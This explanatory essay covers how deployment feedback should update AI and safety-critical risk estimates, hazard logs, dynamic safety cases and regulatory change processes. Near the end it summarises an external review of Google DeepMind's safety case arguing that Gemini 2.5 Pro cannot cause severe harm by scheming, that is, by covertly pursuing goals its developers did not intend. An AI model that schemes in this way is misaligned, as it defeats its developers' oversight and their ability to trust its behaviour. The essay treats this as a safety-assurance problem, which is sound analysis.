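*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a model that would keep revising an AI system's risk estimate while the system runs, using only its inputs and outputs. The model divides the risk among the system's data, its hardware and its model or algorithm. Nobody can observe these risks directly, so CENTRY infers them. In each cycle it predicts the system's behaviour, measures how far the actual behaviour departs from the prediction, revises its estimates for the three sources and selects an intervention from a permitted set.

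The worked example is an assistant that looks up documents to answer clinicians' questions about medicines. It has usually answered questions about taking two drugs together cautiously, for instance by citing a source or suggesting a review. This time it replies, without a source, that no special review or monitoring is needed. CENTRY had given replies of this kind a probability of 4%. It measures surprise as the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 3.22, above the alert threshold of 2.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, it then rates the risk from data at 0.977, from hardware at 0.011 and from the model at 0.036. The data rating is high enough to trigger the strongest of three measures, in which CENTRY disconnects an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. CENTRY forecasts that the data rating will then fall to 0.02.

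This design is appealing because an observation leads to an action within one cycle, without first going through a complaints department. So far, the work is purely mathematical. Banerjee and Raju have run no experiments, and in their example they assume the estimates behind the rating of 0.977 instead of deriving them from data. A rating is not a probability of harm, and converting it into one would require calibration against real outcomes.

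Tracing a fault to its source may be the hardest part. CENTRY would learn to do this from past cases whose causes investigators had established, and such cases are scarce for AI systems. One of the paper's theorems gives how many observations are enough to tell two suspected sources apart. If a fault shifts each observation by one standard deviation, about 40 independent observations are enough for 95% reliability, but successive conversations with one assistant may be far from independent.

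Behaviour can be dangerous without being unusual. If an assistant has always given the same wrong advice, a model trained on its past answers will not flag that advice. Banerjee and Raju recognise this, and CENTRY updates its ratings every cycle, even when nothing unusual has happened. But its three sources do not include human oversight or the setting of use. If clinicians stopped checking the assistant's answers, the risk to patients would rise without any change in the behaviour that CENTRY observes.

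### When nothing has gone wrong yet

For severe harms, the field data often show a long run with no events. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* trials without an event still allow a rate of nearly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 1,000 infusions without an unattended blockage, the true rate could still be three in 1,000, which is 300 times the one in 100,000 that the pump's manufacturer assumed. It would take 300,000 infusions without a blockage of this kind to support the manufacturer's figure.

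*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same limit for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Waymo, one of the leading developers, had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads at the time.

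Engineers usually know something about a design before it goes on the road, and they can express that knowledge as a Bayesian prior. But a complete prior also contains details that nobody can justify, and these can determine the result when there are few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior they can defend, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with that part would give.

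In the example that Zhao and colleagues work through, the developer aims for a fatality rate *ε* that is one hundredth of the human rate *p*. The assessor is willing to state only a confidence *θ* that the car has reached this goal. When there have been no fatalities, the least favourable prior puts probability *θ* exactly at the goal and the rest just above the human rate, where the car is unsafe but hard to catch. After *n* miles, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is close to

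*θe*^(−*εn*) / [*θe*^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*pn*)].

This reaches 95% after 69 million miles if *θ* is 90%, but only after 476 million if *θ* is 10%, which is more than the 275 million the simple rule requires. So the method does not always make approval easier, and its result depends heavily on *θ*. An assessor who overstates the initial confidence can reduce the required driving by about 400 million miles. The method offers some protection against this, because no amount of driving will support a claim stronger than the goal.

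All these calculations assume that one trial does not affect the next. But a long period without failures may only mean that conditions were easy, as when a car drives through weeks of dry weather. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when trials may be related, a failure-free record can eventually reduce confidence in the system unless the assessor was confident enough at the start.

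Another approach is to start with a more limited prediction. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, whereas there might be only 1,000 flight tests before certification. Those tests cannot support a prediction for the aircraft's whole lifetime, but they may support one for the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. Deployment feedback thus becomes part of the case for approval. This approach requires a small initial deployment, so a company cannot use it if it releases a chatbot to all its users on the same day.

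Precursor events are lesser failures that can lead to an accident. Examples include the alarm failures at the tank and the Lion Air flight before the first 737 MAX crash. Precursor events are useful because they are much more common than accidents. At the taxiing aircraft's original rate, an operator would wait an average of about 62,500 operations for a runway departure, but the operator saw four control failures in ten operations.

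Precursors provide the least evidence about the last control in the chain. The tank's valve faced only four demands in a year. Because every valve failure causes a spill, the plant cannot measure the valve's failure rate from field data without having accidents, so it has to test the valve deliberately. Multiplying failure rates can also underestimate the risk if one cause defeats several controls. Suppose the valve fails on 2% of demands overall, but on 20% of those where the alarm has already failed, because both depend on the same power supply. The chance of a spill is then ten times the result of multiplying the two overall failure rates.

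### When reports are missing or lack detail

If only one event in *k* reaches the manufacturer, the estimated rate is too low by a factor of *k*, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Suppose nurses fail to deal with 10% of the pump's alarms but report only one such failure in ten. Among 10,000 alarms there are 1,000 failures and 100 reports. The manufacturer adds 9,900 apparent successes and 100 failures to its prior of Beta(99, 1) and gets Beta(9999, 101), which has the same mean of 0.99. The field data seem to strongly confirm its original estimate of a 1% failure rate, although the true rate is 10%.

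If under-reporting is steady from year to year, the trend in a manufacturer's field reports may be reliable even though the level is not. Under-reporting still distorts any comparison between those reports and an estimate made before release. A campaign that persuades hospitals to report twice as often will also make the risk appear to double.

Complete counts can still omit important details, such as the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by missing a real danger. They ask how many error-free decisions it would need after a single mistake before an assessor could again have 95% confidence in it. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before the mistake. An assessor who knew which kind of mistake it was and accounted for both kinds would require about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times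 as many as an assessor who recorded only "a failure". Under weaker assumptions about the monitor, no number would be enough. The assessor with the vaguer record had also used conservative Bayesian inference and would have thought the result was cautious. These are theoretical results for extremely reliable software, but a pump manufacturer can easily follow the practical advice, which is to record missed blockages and false alarms separately.

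### When the product or its surroundings change

Old data can hide the effect of a redesign. Suppose a control works on 990 of 1,000 demands before a software update lowers its true success rate to 90%. If it then fails on ten of the next 100 demands, an analyst who pools all the data gets a failure rate of 1.8%, when the true rate is 10%. The taxiing example has a mild form of this problem, because its prior comes from tests done before the operator relaxed the control. The success rate is 60% for the ten operations since then, compared with 71% for the pooled data.

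Discarding all the old data would be wasteful if the change was small. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it an assessor can keep. In the paper's example, an unchanged self-driving car has operated without failure through autumn and winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that spring and summer are no more dangerous. In this case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, so a much longer winter record would add little.

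Zhao and colleagues consider a new version of a car whose predecessor has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. This is more than the original version drove, because the assessor had direct reasons to trust the first design but can judge the second only by comparison. A developer that replaces its AI model every few weeks may never build up a useful record for any one version.

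### When the hazard is not in the model

Updating changes the numbers in a risk model but not its structure. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. The part of the aircraft's model that Denney and Pai present has two causes of straying from the centreline, a faulty controller and obscured markings. If an aircraft swerved off the runway to avoid a maintenance vehicle, the analyst could only record the event under a cause that didn't fit or leave it out. Their method does not yet cover changes to the structure, such as replacing one control with another.

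Comparing predicted and actual totals can at least expose the gap. The model's original estimate implies two runway departures in 125,000 operations. If that estimate were right, the odds against eight or more would be about 900 to one, so an operator that saw eight would know something was wrong with the model. To find out what, someone would have to investigate the eight events and add the missing cause. Missing causes may be more common with AI, since Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can produce new paths to failure that no diagram of event sequences includes.

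## Revising the hazard list and the safety case

Correcting the estimate for a known hazard differs from dealing with a hazard that nobody has listed. If nurses ignore the infusion pump's alarm more often than the manufacturer assumed, the hazard log already has an entry for interrupted drug delivery, and someone has to correct a number in it. If customers in debt start asking a bank's card-payment chatbot whether to stop paying their rent, the log may cover wrong balances and leaked account details but not a customer losing her home. The bank then has no estimate to revise, no control to check and no limit to compare the risk with.

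Sometimes a harm is on the hazard list but its cause is not, as when an aircraft swerves to avoid a maintenance vehicle. Treating such a cause as a new hazard is usually safer, because the team chose the existing controls for other causes. For example, disengaging a faulty camera system does not help when a vehicle is in the way.

To decide whether an event reveals a new hazard, a reviewer can check whether an existing entry covers both the event and what explains it. This works only if the entries are specific. Almost any event fits under "chatbot gives incorrect information", so a bank with an entry that broad may never discover a new hazard.

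### From an incident to a new entry

Suppose a customer complains that the chatbot advised her to pay her card bill before her rent, and that her landlord is now evicting her. The bank first has to review the incident. It needs the conversation and the model version and instructions in use that day. It also has to ask the customer what she did next, because the chatbot's log will not show it.

The bank then compares the system described in its risk assessment with the one in use. In the assessment, customers ask about card payments and a bad answer costs them a late fee, but some actual customers ask which bills to skip. The comparison should cover what people actually do, which may differ from the manual. *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides by Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, shows pages from the handbook that Boeing 757 pilots consult when something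 goes wrong, followed by the same pages with pilots' annotations. An assessment based on the printed pages could describe a procedure that crews have since altered.

The bank next adds the new entry, which records the hazard (advice on essential bills that ignores the consequences of not paying them), its causes, the possible harm and its severity, a first estimate of probability, and the existing controls, of which there are none. The entry also needs an owner and a status. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of safety cases for advanced AI, notes that a tracking system linked to the hazard log can assign actions for each unacceptable hazard. Without such a link, the bank could describe the problem accurately but have nobody working on it.

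The entry should lead to new requirements that a tester can check, such as "The chatbot must not advise anyone to withhold rent." A requirement like "The chatbot must be careful with vulnerable customers" is too vague to test. The bank might require the chatbot to decline all questions about other bills, or to pass them to a human adviser.

Finally, the bank has to check related hazards. The assumption that customers ask only about cards probably supported other entries too, so the bank should find every entry that depends on it. Advice about energy bills or about borrowing from an illegal lender could be just as harmful. This search is practical only if the log records assumptions, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend. The bank also has to check the new control, because if customers wait two days for the adviser, some will miss the rent deadline anyway.

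Few teams seem to have good tools for this work. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people whose work involved possible harms from AI systems. None of them described specialised software for hazard analysis. Teams kept spreadsheets, which they had to update by hand and which made it hard to trace a hazard to the part of the system it concerned. One participant said the team has to start again as soon as it finishes a review. Another had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred. This rewards people for speaking up, but an employee whose warning led the company to prevent the failure would get no bonus. The sample is small, partly because the subject touches on liability, and the researchers had to approach 37 people to find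 these eight.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis and PHASE

A company that adds hazards to its list only after incidents has to wait for someone to be hurt, or nearly hurt. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson proposed the theory of accidents behind it in the early 2000s and later developed the method with John Thomas. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its steps, which the infusion pump can illustrate.

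The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a patient, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on a controlled process and receives feedback from it. Here the nurse controls the pump, and the alarm gives her feedback. Her beliefs about what the pump is doing are called her "process model".

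For each action in the diagram, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe. It might be missing, harmful in the circumstances, too early or too late, or it might last too long or stop too soon. Silencing the alarm while the line is still blocked is unsafe. The analysts then look for reasons the nurse might do it, and one is that she has heard dozens of false alarms and expects another. A failure mode and effects analysis could easily miss this, because neither the alarm nor any other component has failed.

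The same kind of diagram can expose a gap in deployment feedback. If the analysts include the manufacturer in it, they have to draw the route by which reports from the ward reach the designers, or notice that there isn't one. Rismani and colleagues found similar gaps in their own case studies. People who build a model often use data that another group collected earlier, and have no way to tell that group about problems.

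PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) adapts STPA for AI. It widens the list of losses to include harms such as lost privacy or creativity. It also allows for an AI system whose role changes. A program that warns doctors about possible sepsis is an adviser if they can ignore it, but effectively a controller if hospital policy obliges them to follow it. Most relevant to deployment, PHASE adds a class of causes in which retraining, an update or wider use outpaces the existing safeguards. Analysts can record these changes to the system or its use in the diagram and check again which actions have become unsafe.

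Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems: a sepsis warning for premature babies in the Netherlands, an automatic insulin controller in Canada, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the sepsis study, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and one meeting with a developer. The insulin study involved monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the image generator study drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The analyses produced nine control diagrams and some plausible hazards. For example, a doctor might trust the sepsis model too much, a danger that an audit of the model alone could miss if its accuracy was acceptable.

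The two medical systems were still in development, so they could not show how well PHASE finds new hazards after release. Rismani and colleagues report no design change in any of the three systems, though feedback from a pilot with students led to changes in the guideline's wording. In describing continued monitoring, Rismani and colleagues also do not specify what event should prompt a new analysis or who should carry it out, so a company would have to add both.

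### A checklist for every stage

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach and starts from a list of 24 "AI hazards" from the literature, such as incorrect data labels, poor model design and data drift. It uses the term for root causes, so most entries are reasons why a system might become dangerous more than descriptions of a danger.

A team goes through the list at each of five stages: scoping, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. It selects the entries that can arise at that stage and in that application. It then assesses each one against a criterion, treats those that fail, and repeats this until they pass or it concludes that they cannot. If it concludes that they cannot, it has to tell the developer and add other safeguards. The team also documents its reasons for leaving an entry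 out, so that a later reviewer can challenge them when conditions change.

Only seven of the 24 entries apply to the monitoring stage, and just two of those, data drift and concept drift, apply to no other stage. Discriminatory bias in the data is listed under data preparation. If a product's users changed after release in a way that made its errors fall mainly on one group, a team using the list would be reminded to check for data drift but not to recheck for bias. A fixed list also gives a team no way to find hazards missing from it, though Schnitzer and colleagues plan to extend theirs.

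Schnitzer and colleagues tested their framework on a neural network that detects a type of electrical fault capable of starting wildfires. They simulated the process for four of the 24 hazards in three interview sessions, four hours in total, with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. They ruled out discriminatory bias because the data were only measurements of voltage and current. For data drift, they noted that power grids differ in temperature and humidity, and planned to compare operating data with the training data at regular intervals and retrain the network if the two diverged. The plan is sensible, but nobody had yet compared it with experience from a working grid. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the case showed the framework's effectiveness, but four hours of simulated decisions are not enough to establish that.

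### Hazards that other organisations have found

Public incident databases let a company learn from other organizations' incidents. An airline that reads about Air Canada's chatbot can add the risk of a chatbot inventing a refund policy to its own hazard log before a passenger relies on one. The company follows the same steps as for an internal incident, but also has to judge whether its product is similar enough to the other one for the hazard to apply.

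The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) summarizes a workshop where Jill Crisman of the UL Digital Safety Research Institute described one such database, which her institute is building with the Responsible AI Collaborative. It is meant to hold a history of AI's impacts, indexed by context, and Crisman hoped the public would be able to report harms from daily life. She also expected the database to help researchers agree on terms for harms and incidents, which they must do before counting them. The summary gives no example of a product that changed because of an entry.

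Another speaker, Erie Meyer of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said her agency had used its public complaints database to study chatbots in banking. Searching for "human" found useful complaints because many customers wrote that they could not reach a human, without mentioning a chatbot. A bank could search its own complaints the same way. In this case a regulator did the study, so a bank would still have had to read it and make changes.

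Such databases contain voluntary reports and no count of uses, so they are better for adding hazards to the log than for estimating probabilities.

### Dynamic safety cases and safety performance indicators

A hazard log records what could go wrong, while a safety case argues that the product is acceptably safe despite those hazards. The argument is usually a tree in which a broad claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence such as test results. Habli lists what a safety case depends on, including the design, the operating environment, the estimated risks and the effectiveness of the controls. The safety case also depends on the claim that the list of hazards is sufficient, and every new entry in the hazard log calls that claim into question.

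One change can affect many parts of a safety case's argument. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect". The paper adds that standards require organisations to revise their safety cases but offer little advice on how to do it.

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed connecting the safety argument to operational data. Habli's slides based on that paper divide the work into four activities. Engineers identify the argument's weak points and choose variables that would reveal problems there. They monitor those variables, analyse how the data affect their confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system, its environment or the argument.

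Rules can automate part of the response. In one of Habli's examples, an argument assumes that traffic density stays below a certain level. If density reaches that level, a rule removes every branch that depends on the assumption. In another, when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. The second rule is more useful for deployment feedback because it gives a person something to do.

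UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, makes a version of this idea mandatory. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. A breach means the claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as a backup system that keeps activating unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

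The standard also has one clause on collecting breaches and another on using the data to improve the product. Companies must link the data to the version of the product that generated them, which helps to separate records from before and after a redesign. When they update the software, they must consider whether the indicators need updating too.

Ratiu and colleagues sort the possible responses to a breach into changes to the safety case, to operations and to the system itself. The company might correct the argument or add an indicator. It might make the cars drive more slowly, keep them out of certain areas or take the whole fleet off the road. It might also change the software or the data used to train it.

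How quickly the company must act depends partly on the size of the fleet. Suppose a fault causes one crash per million miles and each car drives 200 miles a day. A fleet of 100 cars will average one crash every 50 days, and a fleet of 5,000 will average one a day. A week-long investigation may be quick enough for a trial but far too slow for a commercial service, unless the company restricts the cars while it investigates.

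### One claim, from assumption to design task

Denney and Pai's example of a taxiing aircraft shows how a breach could lead to a design change. The aircraft's safety case is an argument that the risk of leaving the runway is acceptable because the controls work and the causes are no more frequent than expected. One supporting claim is that the aircraft will stop relying on its neural network in time if the network's position estimates become unreliable. This assumes that operators will not change the disengagement distance set by the designers.

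The indicator for this claim is the limit of two failures in ten operations. After the operator lengthened the distance, four failures occurred, breaching the limit. Denney and Pai's prototype software lists each indicator in a table beside the claims and controls it concerns, and shows breached indicators in red.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, consider how a warning of this kind should spread up the argument. Under a strict rule, one red claim turns every claim above it red. Under a permissive rule, a claim turns red only if none of its supporting claims is still green. Since the aircraft's other controls still work, the permissive rule would not turn the top claim red, and a manager who looked only there might see no reason to act. The strict rule would show the problem, but it would also turn the top claim red for every minor breach, and managers might come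 to treat the warning as nurses treat the pump's alarm.

The slides also suggest what to do when the estimated risk rises, depending on where the increase came from and whether the risk is still within its target.

| What the data show | Risk within the target | Risk above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and controls perform as expected, but the harm is more frequent | The design is incomplete | The design is unsafe, so stop operating |
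| Causes are more frequent, but the controls perform as expected | Improve the controls or accept the risk | Reassess the risk and add controls or redesign |
| Some controls perform worse than expected | Improve those controls | Stop operating, reassess the risk and add controls or redesign |

The top row is the one most likely to point to an unlisted hazard.

Denney and Pai's worked example stops at the new risk estimate. Engineers might then withdraw the claim that the aircraft disengages its network in time, along with every conclusion that depends on it. The operator would temporarily use human pilots to taxi on wet runways at dusk. The engineers would change the design to lock the disengagement distance, so that an operator could change it only with the approval of the engineers responsible for the safety case. After installing the lock, they would restore the claim if new data supported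 it.

Ten further operations would be weak support, because a control that still failed 40% of the time would have about a 17% chance of staying within the two-failure limit. If the engineers required two successful sets of ten in a row, the chance would fall below 3%.

The method does not yet include a process for updating the system and its safety case. Denney and colleagues listed this process among their next steps in 2023, and Denney and Pai still left it to future work in 2024.

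### How far practice has got

Dynamic safety cases remain largely a research subject. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications "remain scarce" ten years after the original proposal. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes an existing tool that re-evaluates claims as new evidence arrives and can alert developers when one has failed. The developers then "may" update the system. As with most of the standards, the safety argument is linked more firmly to the evidence than to the design.

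The gap is wider for advanced AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers compared the safety case with normal practice in safety-critical industries. According to their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind described three ways the model might do harm but did not put them in a structured hazard log with causes, consequences and severity ratings, or argue that no other ways mattered.

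The reviewers found no defined mechanism for keeping the safety case valid over time. They expected triggers for a new evaluation, such as a model update or a wider deployment, and a process for feeding near misses and odd behaviour back into the hazard log. The published case instead covers immediate successors of the model within four months. A time limit is useful because it expires even if nobody notices a problem, but a model that gained powerful new tools in the first week could remain covered for the rest of the period. The reviewers worked from published documents, so Google DeepMind may have records that they did not see.

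Feakins and colleagues argue that work on safety cases for advanced AI concentrates on justifying the release of a finished model, whereas a conventional safety case starts with development and continues until the system is retired.

### Failures that no indicator covers

An indicator can only measure what an engineer thought to measure. Breaching its threshold shows that a claim is false, but the claim can also be false while the indicator stays within the threshold. Ratiu and colleagues add that a safety case for a self-driving car is too large for every claim to have an indicator. They list the objection that no set of indicators could be sufficient for a complex system in an open environment, and do not claim to have refuted it.

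As a partial answer, Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. The set of indicators has a gap if a crash happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator, or if a high-level claim fails while all the indicators below it look normal. In the second case, engineers may learn of the gap from a near miss, before anyone is hurt. Other checks look for breaches that arrive faster than staff can analyse them or whose cause nobody can find. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tested these checks. The check on crashes is also a lagging indicator, so it works only after the harm that the system was supposed to prevent.

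Habli responds that accidents are rarely total surprises. The information usually exists, but it is hard to find or complicated to analyse, or people give it low priority. The 737 MAX supports his view, since Boeing had its test pilot's warning about MCAS six years before the first crash. He is less clearly right about AI products that people can use for almost anything, although even there a complaint often comes before a disaster. In either case, a company should look beyond its indicators. UL 4600 has a clause on using other data to improve them, and for the bank's chatbot the most valuable data might be complaints in customers' own words.

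### Looser thresholds and better paperwork

A company under pressure can end a breach by raising the threshold, but it can also raise the threshold unintentionally. The update rule that Denney and colleagues describe bases the number of failures allowed in the next set of operations on the latest estimate of the failure rate. If a control failed in ten of 200 tests, or 5%, the limit for the next 100 operations is five failures. If 20 occur, the combined rate becomes 30 in 300, or 10%, and the limit for the following 100 operations rises to ten. The control can then fail twice as often as it did in the tests without causing another breach.

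It is right to revise the estimate, but the alarm limit should not change automatically with it. The fixed target for the final harm offers some protection, because the estimated risk will eventually exceed that target if enough controls deteriorate, but by then the operator may have used up most of the safety margin. It is better to count failures against the original requirement, as Denney and Pai later did. A threshold may still need to change when the product does, but someone other than the person whose results have breached it should approve the change and record why.

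The most serious objection is that a company can revise the safety case without changing the product. Denney and Pai want the argument to be consistent with the system in operation. An operator can do this by making the aircraft safer, or by lowering the claimed success rate of the disengagement control from 75% to 71%. The second option makes the document accurate, but the aircraft is as likely to leave the runway as before. Habli's rule for removing a branch of the argument has the same weakness if nobody has to deal with the hazard that the branch covered.

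Safety engineers have long known about this problem. Habli quotes a warning about "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety" from the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins lists confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and treating safety cases as paperwork among the weaknesses of current practice. Frequent updates could make these habits worse, because a document that changes every week looks well maintained.

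Sometimes it is reasonable to change only the document. Denney and colleagues point out that operational data may show a design to be more conservative than necessary, and a small increase in risk may not justify a redesign. The company should then record who accepted the risk and why. Otherwise, a breach should stay open until someone has changed the product or how people use it, much as a failure report stays open under FRACAS. Ratiu and colleagues propose, among other checks, looking for further breaches of the same indicator after the company has responded. This would help to show whether the change was real, but only if the company has not moved the threshold in the meantime.

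## Changing a product after approval

Legal requirements can also delay a safety fix. A regulator approves a particular design, so a company that knows how to make its product safer may have to wait for permission to change it.

Suppose a company sells a program that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The regulator cleared it after tests on scanners from two makers. Hospitals then buy scanners from a third maker, whose images have slightly different contrast, and the program starts to miss bleeds. The company retrains its model on images from the new scanners, and it misses fewer bleeds. But the retrained model may legally count as a significantly changed device. If it does, the hospitals have to keep using the version the company knows is worse until the regulator clears the new one.

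The rule exists because a change can do harm. Baxter's revised pump software was meant to correct one fault and produced another. The rule covers only changes to the product, so the company may need a new review if it retrains its model, but not if it learns that the cleared model misses one bleed in five on the new scanners and leaves the model unchanged. Other duties, such as recalls, may require the company to act, though usually only once the problem is serious.

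### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA lets a manufacturer describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies for approval. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises the planned changes together with the device, so the manufacturer can make them later without asking again. A law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, presents the plan as a way to avoid a new submission for each significant modification.

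The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). Baumhardt notes in *Small Change* (2025) that the final text differs little from the draft, except that it covers AI in general, not just machine learning.

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the brain-scan program, the company might describe the modification as "retraining the model to work on CT scanners from additional makers". The method would specify where the new images come from, who labels them, how the company keeps test images out of the training set, and what results the new model must achieve.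 In the impact assessment, the company would weigh the benefit to patients on new scanners against the chance that the model gets worse on the old ones, and explain how the tests guard against that.

Suppose the plan requires the model to pass two tests. The first uses 200 scans with bleeds, all taken on the new scanners, and the lower 95% confidence limit for the share of bleeds found must be at least 90%. The second uses 200 scans with bleeds taken on the old scanners, and the share found may be at most two percentage points below that of the version the FDA cleared, which found 192.

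The first retrained model finds 190 of the 200 bleeds on the new scanners. The lower confidence limit is about 91%, so the model passes this test, though it would have narrowly failed with 188. On the old scanners it finds only 186, three percentage points below the cleared version, so the company cannot release it under the plan. The company adds more images from the old scanners to the training set, retrains the model, and tests it on fresh scans. If the second model meets both requirements, the company can release it without a new application.

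Other changes would need a new review, even if the company had good evidence for them. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* says the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers tell which changes need one. For this invented plan, the results might be as follows.

| Proposed change | Within the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain for a fourth maker's CT scanner | Yes, if it passes the tests | The plan describes this kind of change |
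| Release the first retrained model anyway | No | It failed a test in the plan |
| Use the model on MRI scans | No | The plan covers only CT |
| Use it on children, after clearance for adults | No | The patients are different |
| Let hospitals skip the radiologist when the model finds nothing | No | The model would have a new role in the diagnosis |
| Accept a five-point loss on old scanners | No | This changes the plan itself |

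The plan also limits the build-up of small changes that worried Crabtree and colleagues, because the company compares each new model with the cleared version, not the previous one. Losses could still accumulate in something the company does not test.

A plan works best for hazards that the manufacturer expected. New scanners are easy to foresee, since hospitals buy them all the time. But much of the value of deployment feedback comes from revealing problems that nobody foresaw, and changes to fix them will probably fall outside the plan. Baxter might have planned for adjustments to how sensitively its pumps detect blockages, but it is less likely to have planned to repair a fault that it did not know the pumps had.

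The plan also does not oblige the company to make the changes it permits, such as retraining the model when misses increase. A company short of money could leave an authorised safety improvement unmade for years. The duty to act must come from elsewhere, such as the device rules on corrective action.

### The feedback duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties to look for problems in "high-risk" AI systems and respond to them. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

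Article 9 covers risk management. Schuett described the draft version as a backup for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs throughout the system's life and needs regular review and updating. The provider must identify, estimate and evaluate known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring after sale, and adopt measures to address the risks. As in the ISO/IEC guide, design changes come first where technically feasible.

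The step on adopting measures refers only to the known and foreseeable risks found at the first step. The strict reading, that a provider must evaluate a new risk revealed by monitoring but need not act on it, is hard to defend. Once the provider has evaluated the risk, it is "known" and belongs in the first step the next time round. Another paragraph also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce all the risks identified and evaluated in the process, as far as technically feasible, and to judge the overall residual risk acceptable. Still, the text would be clearer if the last step also referred to the monitoring results.

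A second, deliberate limit is that Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If recruiters accept a program's rankings because they have no time to read applications, the provider can redesign the screen or add a warning, but the article doesn't cover the recruiters' workload.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, based on a written plan. The analysis must show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The data "may be provided by deployers", the organisations that use the system, so the article does not itself guarantee that a provider gets what it needs from them.

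*Article 73*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which most of the technical standards lack. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

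After reporting, the provider must investigate "without delay", assess the risk and take corrective action. This is nearly a full feedback path, but the deadlines apply to the report and not to the correction. A company could report within two weeks and then take a year to make the repair, if it could argue that it had not delayed. The authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures, which puts some pressure on the company.

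The article also says that a company investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. It does not have to wait for their permission. A developer used to correcting faults within hours will find this awkward, but the rule is sensible because investigators can no longer find out why a model failed by examining a retrained version. The company can make the later inquiry easier by keeping an exact copy of the old version.

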